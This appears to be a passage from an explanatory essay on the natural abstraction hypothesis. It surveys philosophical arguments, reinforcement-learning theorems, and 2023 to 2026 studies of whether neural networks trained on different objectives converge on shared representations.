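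The case for the hypothesis resembles Rosch's argument from the 1970s that every learner with a limited memory has a reason to follow the clusters in the world. In a gas, for example, collisions quickly scramble the details, so after a while only quantities like pressure still help anyone predict what the gas will do. An agent that wanted to know where one molecule would be in a minute would need impossibly precise measurements, so its odd goal wouldn't give it a better abstraction than the engineer's.

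Philosophers use the term "natural kinds" for categories, such as protons, that seem to belong to nature itself. In *Natural kinds as categorical bottlenecks*, Franklin-Hall (2014) proposed that natural kinds are the categories that would serve agents with a wide range of aims and abilities, including many that humans lack. Our world has such categories partly because many features cluster in the same individuals, and because those individuals play many different roles. The range of agents is still relative to us, however, so the account makes natural kinds depend somewhat on who is categorizing. The phrase "a wide variety" is a similar weakness in the natural abstraction hypothesis, because almost any two learners will agree if they are similar enough.

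### The pixel game

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, argues directly against the hypothesis. It claims that two learners share abstractions almost entirely because the learners themselves are alike. A learner with a black-and-white camera won't form a concept of blue, and a tarantula won't form a concept of Bulgaria even if it is exposed to lectures on Bulgarian history.

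Defenders of the hypothesis can easily dismiss these cases because the learners differ in their senses or their brains. The author therefore describes a game in which two players differ only in their goals. The board is a 6-by-6 grid of cells, each black or white. Each player sees the whole board and can move a cursor one cell at a time or flip the color of the cell under it. After a million steps, the player gets a score.

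Player A earns a point for each black cell in the top half and each white cell in the bottom half. Player B earns a point for each white cell on the outer rim and each black cell in the central 4-by-4 square. With unlimited memory, either player could store the right color for each of the 36 cells and would need no abstractions. The author assumes that both must use short programs. Player A's program then only has to distinguish the top half from the bottom half, and player B's only has to distinguish the rim from the center.

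| Number of cells | Rim | Center | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Bottom half | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Total | 20 | 16 | 36 |

The author only suspects that trained systems would end up with these groups, but neither player seems to have a use for the other's groups. In each half of the board, 10 of the 18 cells are on the rim, so player B learns nothing about what color a cell should be from knowing which half it is in.

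Now suppose that one player has both goals and learns at the start of each round which score will count. This player needs all four inner groups in the table, with 10, 8, 10 and 8 cells. But if the player always receives the sum of the two scores, the goals cancel out on half of the board. On the top rim, a black cell earns a point under A's rules and a white cell earns one under B's, so the color makes no difference, and the same is true of the bottom center. The player can ignore those 18 cells, blacken the top center and whiten the bottom rim. A second goal therefore adds distinctions most reliably when the player may have to pursue each goal by itself.

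### Adding more goals

The same reasoning works for any set of goals. Let u_g(s, a) be the payoff for goal g when an agent takes action a in state s. An agent with a set of goals G can safely merge two states s and s′ if

u_g(s, a) = u_g(s′, a) for every goal g in G and every action a

Each new goal only adds conditions to this list, so it can split existing groups but never gives the agent a reason to merge states that an earlier goal kept apart. If one goal needs two groups and another needs three, an agent that may have to pursue either goal needs at most six.

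Splitting can happen quickly. Suppose each new goal in the pixel game assigns a desired color to every cell at random. The chance that k such goals all treat two given cells alike is 1/2^k. The board has 630 pairs of cells, so after ten goals the expected number of pairs that no goal has separated is 630/1,024, or about 0.6. Two players with ten random goals each would therefore make almost the same distinctions, even if they had no goal in common.

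The players' agreement gives little support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, because they agree only by leaving nothing out, and a description that keeps every cell separate isn't an abstraction. For the hypothesis to hold, the splitting has to stop early, which would happen if all the goals in some large family depended on the same few summaries. Random goals in the pixel game don't, but goals that involve a tank of gas might well, since most of them depend on its pressure or temperature and hardly any on the position of one molecule.

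Alex Altair, whose conversation with the post's author helped inspire it, suggested that small changes to an agent's goals might change its abstractions only slightly, and that only enormously different goals would change them a lot. That would give "a wide variety" a more exact meaning. To turn the suggestion into a theorem, someone would first have to define the distance between two goals and between two sets of abstractions.

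### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth answered the post in its comments. He agreed that learners need to deal with mostly the same environment, but denied that they need similar goals. He wrote that showing that agents with different goals don't converge would be one of the standard ways to falsify the hypothesis. He added that the goals have to reward fairly general abilities, and that the agents have to acquire them. A narrow or weak agent typically uses only some of the natural abstractions, and similar goals or senses make two weak agents more likely to use the same ones.

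He gave a similar answer about senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, but both became useful abstractions for us as our abilities grew. He expects capable agents to converge on natural abstractions because, in his view, they need them to reason both correctly and efficiently. An agent can reason correctly without them, for instance by simulating every particle, but this takes an enormous amount of computation. Using a bad abstraction takes much less computation but gives wrong answers.

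On this reading, the two pixel players aren't counterexamples, because neither needs any general ability. That is a fair answer, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because a defender can say that any agent with strange abstractions isn't general enough. Wentworth did offer one prediction that also covers weaker agents. He expects the natural abstractions to form a discrete set, so even weak agents should pick from that set rather than from a continuous range.

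Another commenter put both players on the same board. Player A then has to predict which cells player B will flip, so A has a reason to learn about the rim and the center. Other agents' goals are part of the world, and an agent that lives among them may need their categories to predict what they do. The post's author had already discussed a similar case, the dances honeybees use to tell each other where to find nectar. People did work out what the dances mean, but it took years of study by people who specifically wanted to know. Player A might likewise understand "rim" but never use it when choosing colors for its own score.

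The author also allows that an objectively best set of abstractions might exist even if most agents don't use it. General relativity is a better theory of gravity than Newton's, but an agent whose goals require only Newton's theory has little reason to learn it.

### A model that is good enough for one task

Some results in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from rewards, let us check how much depends on Wentworth's condition that agents be general. Many of these systems learn a model of their environment that predicts the reward and the next state after each action. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) examined how accurate such a model has to be.

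A system can plan by repeatedly updating its estimate of how good each state is. Let v be its current estimate, and let γ be a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The update for a state s is

new value of s = average of (reward + γ × v(next state))

The average depends on the model and on the policy, which is the system's rule for choosing actions. Grimm and colleagues call two models value equivalent for a given set of policies and value estimates if the models always produce the same updates.

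For example, suppose a robot in a hallway goes to the kitchen half the time and the bedroom half the time. If both rooms are worth 10, the average value of the next room is 10. A model in which the robot always goes to the kitchen gives the same answer, so it works as well as the true model for this task. If a second task makes the kitchen worth 10 and the bedroom 4, the right average is 7, but the false model still gives 10.

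Grimm and colleagues proved that the set of adequate models can only shrink as the policies and value estimates increase, until in the end only the true model is left. They also found a limit on how much freedom remains. If there are S states and A actions, and the system has to get the right updates for m sufficiently different policies and k sufficiently different value estimates, then

number of independent ways a model can still vary ≤ S × (S × A − m × k)

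With four states, two actions and two policies, the limit is 16 for two value estimates, 8 for three and 0 for four. This is much like the partition argument, except that each additional task rules out models instead of splitting groups.

Limited capacity gives an agent another reason to fit its model to its goals. Grimm and colleagues proved that when a system can't represent the whole environment, the model that best predicts what will happen may give wrong updates for the task, even when another model it could represent would give the right ones. The follow-up paper *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) likewise notes that older methods can put effort into modeling things that don't matter. Grimm and colleagues argue that value equivalence helps explain the success of programs such as MuZero, which plays board games and video games. Narrow agents can therefore have good reasons to drop distinctions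 that other agents need, which gives Wentworth a real reason to restrict his claim to general agents.

### Categories that evolve because they pay

In *Evolving Perceptual Categories* (2014), the philosopher Cailin O'Connor used a two-player game to study how categories might evolve with no designer to choose the goal. One player sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and the other sees only the signal and chooses an action. Both receive the same payoff, which is highest when the action suits the state perfectly and falls as the match gets worse. The game can also represent a single animal, with the signal standing for what happens between its senses and its behavior.

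Suppose there are six shades of ripeness in a row but only two signals. The players do best if one signal covers shades 1 to 3 and the other covers 4 to 6, with actions that suit shades 2 and 5. Similar states share a signal here, but O'Connor points out that similarity affects the evolved categories only through the payoffs. If the same actions have equal payoffs in two states, the states are identical in the game, however different they really are.

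How closely categories follow the world therefore depends on how closely payoffs do. A monkey should react the same way to a leopard 20 feet away and one 21 feet away, because the two situations are almost the same. But if one escape route works against both leopards and human hunters, the monkey has no reason to tell them apart. O'Connor thinks color vision is like this, since surfaces that reflect light in nearly identical ways look alike to us, but so do some that reflect it quite differently. Evolved populations don't always reach the best arrangement, so payoffs are an imperfect guide to which categories will evolve.

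In *Games and Kinds*, O'Connor (2016) applied the same type of model to words. O'Connor questioned whether clusters of properties lead straightforwardly to successful predictions, which is a common reason for expecting words to name those clusters. Words help people act, and where success depends on something other than clusters, there is no reason to expect words to follow them.

The paper also describes how categories can differ even when the goals are the same, because categories can respect the structure of the world and still be partly conventional. For example, if a language has two words for six evenly spaced hues on a color wheel, each word should cover three neighboring hues, but there are three equally good ways to divide the wheel like that. Two communities with identical eyes and needs could settle on different divisions.

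### Many goals and one pair of eyes

The psychologist Donald Hoffman and his collaborators drew a much stronger conclusion from evolution. According to their interface theory of perception, natural selection favors animals that see what is useful, so what they see may bear little resemblance to reality. In computer simulations that supported the theory, creatures that perceived only how valuable things were drove out creatures that perceived them accurately.

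Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, objected that these creatures had only one goal. They describe a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools but finds the best fly larvae in fresh water. Here is a version with invented numbers:

| Saltiness of pool | Value for eggs | Value for food | Average value |
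|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fresh) | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 5 (very salty) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A frog that only laid eggs could see pools 1 and 5 as the same, and also pools 2 and 4. A frog that only ate could merge pools 3, 4 and 5. A frog that does both needs to tell all five apart, because no two pools have the same values for both eggs and food. Perceiving only the average value wouldn't work, because the first three pools would look identical and a frog ready to lay its eggs might choose fresh water. As Berke and colleagues argue, what matters to an animal is how useful something is for its current goal. For the player who received the sum of both pixel scores, by contrast, only the total mattered.

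In their own simulations, the difference between perceiving usefulness and perceiving the world accurately disappeared as the number of independent goals increased, even though natural selection still depended only on usefulness.

The argument also assumes that perception can't change to suit the current goal. If the frog could switch between two ways of seeing, it could use a different grouping for each task. Perception does seem fairly inflexible, and in the brain studies the earliest visual responses were among the least affected by the task. Concepts are much more flexible. A stick looks much the same whether you want to burn it or fight with it, but you can think of it as firewood in one case and a weapon in the other. So Berke and colleagues' result is a good reason to expect creatures with many goals to see similar things, but a weaker reason to expect them to think in the same categories.

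### What a competent agent must have learned

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a certain kind of agent with many goals must learn how its world works, rather than just a long list of tricks. None of the results above shows this. The proof assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which the agent can always see the current state and can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probability of an action leading from one state to another never changes. A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences.

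Suppose that for every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Anyone who can observe what the agent does when given various goals can then estimate each transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent does at least 90% as well as possible on goals with up to 51 steps, the error is at most about 0.11. With up to 501 steps, it is at most about 0.03. Even an agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals with up to 501 steps must have learned enough to keep the error to 0.1 or less.

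The proof uses the agent's choices to estimate probabilities. Suppose you can win a prize by betting either that a coin will come up heads more than 60 times in 100 flips or that it won't. If you know the coin well, your bet shows whether its chance of heads is above or below about 60%, and bets at other thresholds would narrow it down further. Richens and colleagues give the agent similar either-or goals and see which option it pursues.

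They also proved that agents without foresight don't need such knowledge. An agent that only has to reach its goal with its next action can choose optimally without revealing anything about the transition probabilities. Even farsighted agents can ignore rare events. If P is 0.01, the first agent's maximum error is about 0.02, twice P.

The theorem supports Wentworth's claim that general abilities require general knowledge, but it assumes a very general agent. For each possible transition, the proof needs as many goals as the longest goal has steps. Richens and colleagues ran their experiments in a world with 20 states and 5 actions. For a world of that size, the proof would need 20 × 20 × 5 × 50 = 100,000 goals if the longest had 50 steps. The agents in the experiments failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still extract fairly accurate models of the world from them, and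 these models improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

### Reading a model from an agent's values

Another proof needs fewer goals but more information about the agent. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that learn Q-values, which estimate how much reward will follow from taking a particular action in a particular state. Different worlds can produce the same Q-values. In a maze, for instance, an action's Q-value may show that it brings the agent one step closer to the exit but not which of two equally distant squares it leads to.

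More goals can remove the ambiguity. Suppose an action may lead to any of three rooms, which are worth 10, 6 and 2 for one goal, and the action's Q-value for this goal is 6. If the action always has the same result, it must lead to the second room. If the result can vary, the action might instead lead to the first room half the time and the third room half the time. A second goal for which the rooms are worth 1, 7 and 1 distinguishes these two cases, because the action's Q-value for that goal is 7 in the first case and 1 in the second.

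Letcher and colleagues proved general versions of this for almost all reward functions. In a finite world without chance, exact Q-values for a single goal are enough. In a finite world with chance, exact Q-values for as many goals as there are states are enough. The single-goal result works because nearly every reward function gives each state a slightly different value, which identifies the state. The method can fail if the errors in the Q-values are at least half as large as the smallest difference between those values.

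Even so, the method worked surprisingly well. The researchers trained a simulated robot arm to reach four positions with its fingertip, then extracted a model of the arm's movements from the Q-values. Using only that model, they could plan almost perfectly for goals the arm had never been trained on, such as moving its joints at a particular speed.

They then came close to testing the goal objection. In a simulation of a car on a hill, they trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. The two extracted models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth.

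This is striking evidence that different goals can lead to the same knowledge, but the two goals had similar requirements. A car's speed determines where it will be next, and the hill's slope at each position changes its speed, so either agent had to account for both position and speed. But Player A in the pixel game can ignore the rim. The models also resembled each other much more than they resembled the real car, which is odd. Both agents may have made the same mistakes, but the researchers used the same method to extract both models, so some of the shared errors could come from the method.

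### The same model with different groupings

Both proofs concern knowledge of how one state leads to another, and they take the list of states as given. The car's states are combinations of position and speed because the researchers described them that way. Richens and colleagues also caution that their theorem shows a model is present in the agent's behavior, but not that the agent uses it for any particular purpose. An agent could have a perfect model of every state and still group the states in any way.

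Both pixel players could have perfect models of their game, in which every flip changes one cell and every move shifts the cursor. The top and bottom halves follow the same rules, so nothing in this model suggests dividing the board there. If the cursor can't leave the board, though, moves work differently at the rim, so any player who models them has some reason to notice the rim, however the game is scored.

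A model can therefore make some groupings more useful than others, at least for an agent that wants to make predictions with them. For example, a house might have two lamps. Each hour, the kitchen lamp goes out with probability 0.1 if it is lit and comes on with probability 0.3 if it isn't. For the bedroom lamp, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, and the lamps don't affect each other.

| State now | Chance that the kitchen lamp is lit next hour | Chance that exactly one lamp is lit next hour |
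|---|---|---|
| Both lit | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Only kitchen lit | 0.9 | 0.58 |
| Only bedroom lit | 0.3 | 0.62 |
| Neither lit | 0.3 | 0.46 |

There are 15 ways to divide these four states into groups. Dividing them by whether the kitchen lamp is lit works well, because someone who knows only that can predict whether the lamp will be lit next hour as accurately as someone who knows the state of both lamps. The same is true of the bedroom lamp. Dividing the states by whether the two lamps match doesn't work, because the chance that matching lamps will differ next hour is either 0.26 or 0.46, depending on whether both are lit or both are off.

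This is roughly the situation Wentworth describes, in which agents choose from a short list of good abstractions. Someone who reads in the kitchen needs one of them, and someone who sleeps in the bedroom needs the other. An agent with the strange goal of keeping the lamps matched has to track both, because the four numbers in the last column are all different. It can build its unusual category from the two ordinary ones, much as Barsalou thought people build ad hoc categories from familiar concepts.

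But real things are seldom as separate as these lamps. If someone in the house tends to light one lamp when the other goes out, neither lamp can be predicted perfectly while ignoring the other. Treating them separately will still be accurate enough for some purposes but not for others, so two agents with the same complete model could reasonably disagree about whether to do it.

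## 2023 to 2026: networks trained on different objectives

Researchers can train two artificial neural networks with the same design and the same data, changing only the training objective, and then look inside both to see whether they make the same distinctions. The training objective is the quantity that training improves, such as the share of pictures a network labels correctly. This method approximates an experiment that is impossible with people, which would give two of them the same lifetime of experience but different goals.

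### Comparing two networks

Each layer of a network turns an input, such as a picture, into a list of numbers, which is the network's representation of that input. Researchers compare two networks by measuring representational similarity, the degree to which inputs with similar representations in one network also have similar representations in the other. They don't compare the lists number by number, because one list may be longer and the numbers are in no particular order.

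One of the most common measures is centered kernel alignment, or CKA. To calculate it, take one network and subtract its average list from every input's list. Then, for each pair of inputs i and j, multiply the two lists together number by number and add up the products. The total, Kᵢⱼ, is high if the network represents the two inputs in much the same way. If Lᵢⱼ is the same total for the other network, then

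CKA = (sum of Kᵢⱼ × Lᵢⱼ) / √(sum of Kᵢⱼ² × sum of Lᵢⱼ²)

where the sums run over all pairs of inputs. The score lies between 0 and 1. It stays the same if someone multiplies all of a network's numbers by a constant or rotates the whole arrangement, as the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains.

Suppose the inputs are clips of a running horse, a swimming horse, a running ostrich and a swimming ostrich. "Kind" is 1 for a horse and −1 for an ostrich, and "behavior" is 1 for running and −1 for swimming.

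| One network's numbers | The other network's numbers | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Behavior | 0 |
| Kind | Kind, behavior | 0.71 |
| 3 × kind, behavior | Kind, 3 × behavior | 0.22 |

In the bottom row, both networks contain the same information about the animal and its behavior. The score is low because one network puts the two horses close together and the other puts the two runners close together. So a low CKA can mean that two networks have learned different things, or that they have learned the same things but weight them differently.

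Nearest-neighbor overlap is a simpler measure. For each input, it takes the k nearest inputs in each network and calculates the share that the two networks have in common, then averages these shares over all inputs. If the ten pictures nearest to a picture of a robin in one network include four of the ten nearest in the other, that picture scores 0.4. The score doesn't depend on how close the neighbors are or how the networks arrange the other inputs.

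### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when their objectives, data and types of input differ. The name refers to Plato's prisoners in a cave, who see only the shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are like shadows of the same world, and better networks recover more of that world.

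"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" (2024) compared 78 vision networks and found that the ones that did well on more benchmark tasks represented images more similarly to one another. It also compared vision networks given pictures from Wikipedia with language models given the captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more often the captions it represented as most similar belonged to pictures that the vision networks also represented as most similar.

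One of their explanations is the multitask scaling hypothesis, which says that the more tasks a network has to do, the fewer representations will work for all of them. The proofs about agents with many goals rest on the same reasoning. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) also argues that task diversity is the main cause of convergence.

One result in the 2024 paper suggests that further training on a narrower objective can reduce a network's agreement with language models. CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions, agreed unusually well with language models, but less well after further training on labeling pictures.

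However, the 78 networks differed in objective, data, design and size, so we can't tell from the comparison how much each of these matters. To isolate the effect of the task, researchers would have to keep the world and the network fixed and vary only the questions.

### One world and seven tasks

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small networks of the type used for language models on different geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities. Each city had a random number as its name, and the networks never received the cities' coordinates. They learned to complete lines of text containing a geometric question about some of the cities and its answer. Strictly speaking, the networks had the same objective, predicting the next character, but differed in their tasks.

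Park trained networks on each of the seven tasks separately and looked at how they arranged the cities.

| Task | Question | Arrangement of the cities |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart are two cities? | Threads |
| Triangle area | How large is the triangle between three cities? | Arcs |
| Angle | What angle do three cities form? | A sheet |
| Compass | In which of eight directions does one city lie from another? | Separate clusters |
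| Inside | Does a city lie within the outline of several others? | A diffuse cloud |
| Perimeter | How long is the outline around several cities? | A sheet |
| Crossing | Do the lines joining two pairs of cities cross? | Task not learned |

Excluding the crossing task, CKA between networks trained on different tasks fell as low as 0.48, and the distance network was the least similar to the others. Networks trained on the same task also sometimes differed substantially because of their random starting points.

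Even so, the networks had learned much the same facts. Park tested whether a weighted sum of a network's numbers could predict the coordinates of cities that had not been used to set the weights. For all six tasks that the networks learned, the predictions eventually became very accurate. Even a network that had only answered questions about eight compass directions contained enough information to place each city on the map. In these networks, as in the bottom row of the table of clips, the task changed the arrangement much more than the information.

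Park then trained networks on two or three tasks at once and compared only those with no task in common. For example, one might have learned distance and triangle area, and the other inside and perimeter. In all but the earliest of the four layers compared, average CKA rose to about 0.85 with two tasks and stayed there with three. Among seven of the two-task combinations, any two different combinations scored above 0.84, while reruns of the same combination scored at least 0.89. So changing both tasks made only slightly more difference than changing the random starting point. In a network trained on all seven tasks, a standard method for finding the main directions of variation produced a recognizable map of the world without using the coordinates.

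This is the most direct evidence so far that learners with different tasks can end up with the same representation if each has enough tasks. But the setup favors this result, because the answer to every question depends only on the cities' coordinates. All the goals therefore depend on the same small summary of the world, as the natural abstraction hypothesis requires, whereas the random goals in the pixel game shared no such summary. If some tasks had been about the cities' languages or food, two networks trained on different pairs of tasks might have had much less in common.

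A smaller complication is that networks with more tasks also trained on more varied examples. Every network trained on 42 million lines in total, but each task supplied a million different lines. A network with one task therefore trained on one million lines 42 times each, and a network with two tasks trained on two million lines 21 times each. This variety could account for some of the added agreement. Park describes the result as partial evidence for the multitask hypothesis and notes that it covers only one network design.

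### Adding new cities

A shared map would be most useful if it let a network apply new knowledge to every task. To test whether it does, Park invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and further trained the seven-task network on examples that included them.

When the new examples were about angles, the network could then use the Atlantis cities in the other tasks too, but when they were about distances, it could use those cities only for distances. Park also tried all 21 pairs of tasks, expecting each pair to work at least as well as the better of its two tasks alone. The pairs that included distance tended to do worse than that, so adding correct information about distances interfered with what the network could learn from the other task.

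Park's explanation is that training on distances put the new cities outside the shared map. Weights fitted to the other cities located Atlantis with errors nearly ten times as large when training had included distances as when it hadn't. A network trained on Atlantis from the start placed it as accurately as any other city, so the location itself wasn't the problem. The same problem with distances occurred in a network with about four times as many parameters.

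Park calls distance a divergent task because a network trained on it alone had an unusual arrangement of cities. Across pairs of tasks, the similarity of the single-task networks also partly predicted how well knowledge of Atlantis carried over. But distance was the only clearly divergent task, so its unusual arrangement may not have caused the interference, and Park says the findings are correlational. The findings do show that agreement at one time doesn't guarantee agreement later. Two learners could start with the same map and learn about the same new place through different tasks, and only one of them might be able to use that knowledge in other tasks.

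### Sixty-four vision networks

Results from larger networks trained on photographs are more mixed. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks that represent one set of pictures similarly also represent another set similarly. They used 64 vision networks and 23 datasets, including ordinary photographs, flowers and medical images. For each dataset, they calculated the CKA of every pair of networks, then correlated these scores between datasets.

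The correlations averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. So if two networks are more alike than most on one dataset, they usually are on another, but there are many exceptions. The networks fell into three groups by training objective:

- Supervised networks learned to predict labels that people had given to pictures.
- Image-text networks learned to match pictures with captions.
- Self-supervised networks learned without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of a picture or matching two views of it.

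When the researchers plotted the networks by similarity, those with the same objective tended to cluster together, but networks did not obviously group by design or size. Image-text networks were the most similar to one another. Similarities were most consistent across datasets among self-supervised networks, and least consistent between image-text and supervised networks. Ciernik and colleagues suggest that training with labels and captions tunes networks to particular categories, so their features carry over less well to pictures of other things. If so, these networks somewhat resemble the people who learned to tell Deegers from Lokads and ignored features that the two kinds of bug shared.

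This is good evidence that objectives matter, but their effect may be smaller than it appears. Only image-text networks were trained on the largest datasets, and all the networks trained on one large labeled collection were supervised. Differences in the data could therefore account for some of the apparent effect.

The study also found that many pairs of highly accurate networks had quite different representations on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. It found no such pairs on datasets about a single subject, such as flowers. This may be because there are several ways to classify a varied collection accurately, but fewer ways to tell similar flowers apart.

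### Same data, different objectives

Other experiments, described in *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (2025), gave networks the same or overlapping data but different labels, and therefore different tasks. According to a summary in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), networks were more alike if they shared more data or more tasks, especially if they shared both.

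Changing a network's objective can drastically change what it learns. *Different representation learning objectives recover distinct latent structures* (2026) used psychological measures of teachers and children. With an objective that rewarded matching the two, the correct match was among the top ten candidates 56% of the time. A multi-task objective separated groups with different behavior much more clearly, but cut the rate of correct matches to 4%. It lost some of what the simpler objective had captured, presumably because the added tasks led the network to learn a different structure.

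The effect also depends on the part of the network. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026), networks of the same design learned to sort pictures into 2 to 64 broad classes instead of the usual 1,000. Training affected how well the networks matched activity in the brain's higher visual areas. It had little effect on the match with early visual areas, and an untrained network matched the macaque's primary visual cortex best.

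### Do networks agree on neighbors or on distances?

In 2026 researchers also began to dispute the measurements of how alike networks are. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argued that larger networks can look more alike on these measurements even if they aren't.

Part of the problem is that unrelated networks don't score zero on CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average scores of two networks when someone pairs their inputs at random. For n inputs, these are

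CKA by chance = √(p × q) / (n − 1)

neighbor overlap by chance = k / (n − 1)

where p and q measure how many dimensions each network effectively uses. With 1,024 inputs and 100 effective dimensions in both networks, CKA is about 0.10 by chance. Neighbor overlap with k = 10 is only about 0.01, and it stays there however large the networks are.

The other problem is that researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, and two 40-layer networks have 1,600, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score.

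To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the right pictures, and repeated the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. They took as a threshold the score that only about 5% of the shuffles exceeded. The calibrated score is then

(real score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

or zero if the real score is below the threshold.

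They applied this to 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model, using 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that concentrates on small distances showed no agreement after calibration. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them, and named this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student.

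If this is right, networks trained on different objectives could converge on which things are most alike while still differing in how they represent the relations among everything else.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objected that this comparison mixed up two differences. Neighbor overlap looks at small groups of inputs and ignores distances, while CKA looks at all the inputs and uses distances. The paper therefore added a measure that covers all the inputs but ignores distances. It counts the links that two networks' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs.

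For the same 204 pairs, tree overlap rose with the networks' capability much as neighbor overlap did, and the two measures had a rank correlation of .968. You and colleagues then gave each shared link a weight that depended on how well its lengths in the two networks matched:

weight = e^(−|log(length in one network / length in the other)| / τ)

where each network's lengths are relative to its own typical large distance. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If a link is 10% longer in one network, its weight is about 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1, and almost zero when τ is 0.01.

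| τ | Neighbor agreement that remains | Tree agreement that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At that setting, a mismatch of even a few percent counts as nearly complete disagreement, so the drop to below 6% is less dramatic than it sounds. The advantage of more capable networks also shrank as the test became stricter, which is more informative. On this account, networks with different objectives come to share a pattern of connections across the whole set of inputs, but the distances can still vary.

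### Why global agreement remains an open question

Shi and colleagues found weaknesses in both arguments. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In their measurements, such links made up about 88% of the links that a vision network and a language model shared. Tree overlap therefore mostly repeats neighbor overlap and adds little evidence that the two models agree on a larger scale.

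They also argued that calibration could remove a real trend in CKA. For instance, suppose the best pair of layers scores 0.50 and would score only 0.10 by chance, while another pair would score 0.45 by chance. The shuffled analysis also picks the highest-scoring pair each time, so the threshold is about 0.45. The calibrated score is then only 0.09, but it would be 0.44 using the best pair's own chance score. They checked how CKA changed with size in four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision networks.

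| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | .89 | −.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | .68 | −.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | .88 | .18 |
| Pythia | .93 | .89 |

It would be strange if larger models really became less like vision networks in one family and more like them in another. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, from the middle or the end of each network, calibration did not change the direction of the trend in any of the four families. But calibrating each pair of layers separately before picking the best pair also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, which they had not expected. There were only three LLaMA-1 models, so that trend is weak evidence.

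Neighbor overlap can also be sensitive to how the data are processed. Huh and colleagues had clipped extreme values before comparing networks. Without clipping, the trends for BLOOMZ at the middle layers reversed from growing agreement to growing disagreement, changing from .70 to −1.00 for CKA and from .84 to −.92 for neighbor overlap. Since one processing choice can reverse the result, a single trend from one set of pictures doesn't deserve much weight.

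The agreement is also small. With 256 pictures and k = 10, the typical overlap between a vision network and a language model was 0.091, or about one neighbor in eleven. With 16,384 pictures it was 0.0085, or less than one in a hundred. According to Shi and colleagues, Koepke and colleagues had taken a similar drop as a sign that networks share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues replied that the ten nearest pictures out of 16,384 are much closer together than the ten nearest out of 256, so the larger set at least partly tests finer distinctions. The overlap was also further above chance in the larger set, at about 14 times the chance level compared with just over twice in the smaller one, so the agreement is real even though most neighbors differ.

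### Can a new objective change the distances but keep the order?

Shi and colleagues also studied objectives more directly, using two that have nearly the same aim. Both reward a network for giving similar representations to inputs that belong together, such as two views of one picture, and different representations to other inputs. In an idealized model with enough data, they proved that if D is the squared distance between two inputs under one objective, it becomes

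2 × (1 − e^(−D / 2t))

under the other, where t is a setting of the first objective. If t is 0.5, squared distances of 0.5 and 2 become 0.79 and 1.73. The larger one is now about twice the smaller instead of four times, but it is still larger. The two objectives therefore produce the same order of distances, and the same neighbors, with a different geometry.

In this way, objectives could affect distances but not neighbors. But in a simulation of the idealized model, learners needed about 17 billion examples before nearly all pairs agreed on the order of distances among just eight inputs. When Shi and colleagues trained real networks on 500,000 small pictures, all 64 pairs with different objectives failed their test of agreement on neighbors. Some of this disagreement probably comes from chance differences between runs, which Park also found. Still, the result counts against the idea that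 networks given the same data will agree on neighbors whatever their objective, at least with this much training.

### What the networks have in common

Nearly all of this research except Park's relies on material that people made. Photographers choose what to photograph and often put one object in the middle of the frame. People write captions about what they think is worth mentioning, and they label pictures using categories they already have. Even a self-supervised network, which receives no labels, learns from pictures that people chose to take. Two networks could therefore agree because both learned human interests from their data, even if their objectives are very different.

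The review *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) lists many cases in which networks trained on different tasks, objectives or types of data learned similar representations. It also notes that if a network's internal structure mainly reflects its data, researchers who study networks may really be studying the data. For the natural abstraction hypothesis, it matters greatly whether that structure comes from the world or from the people who recorded it.

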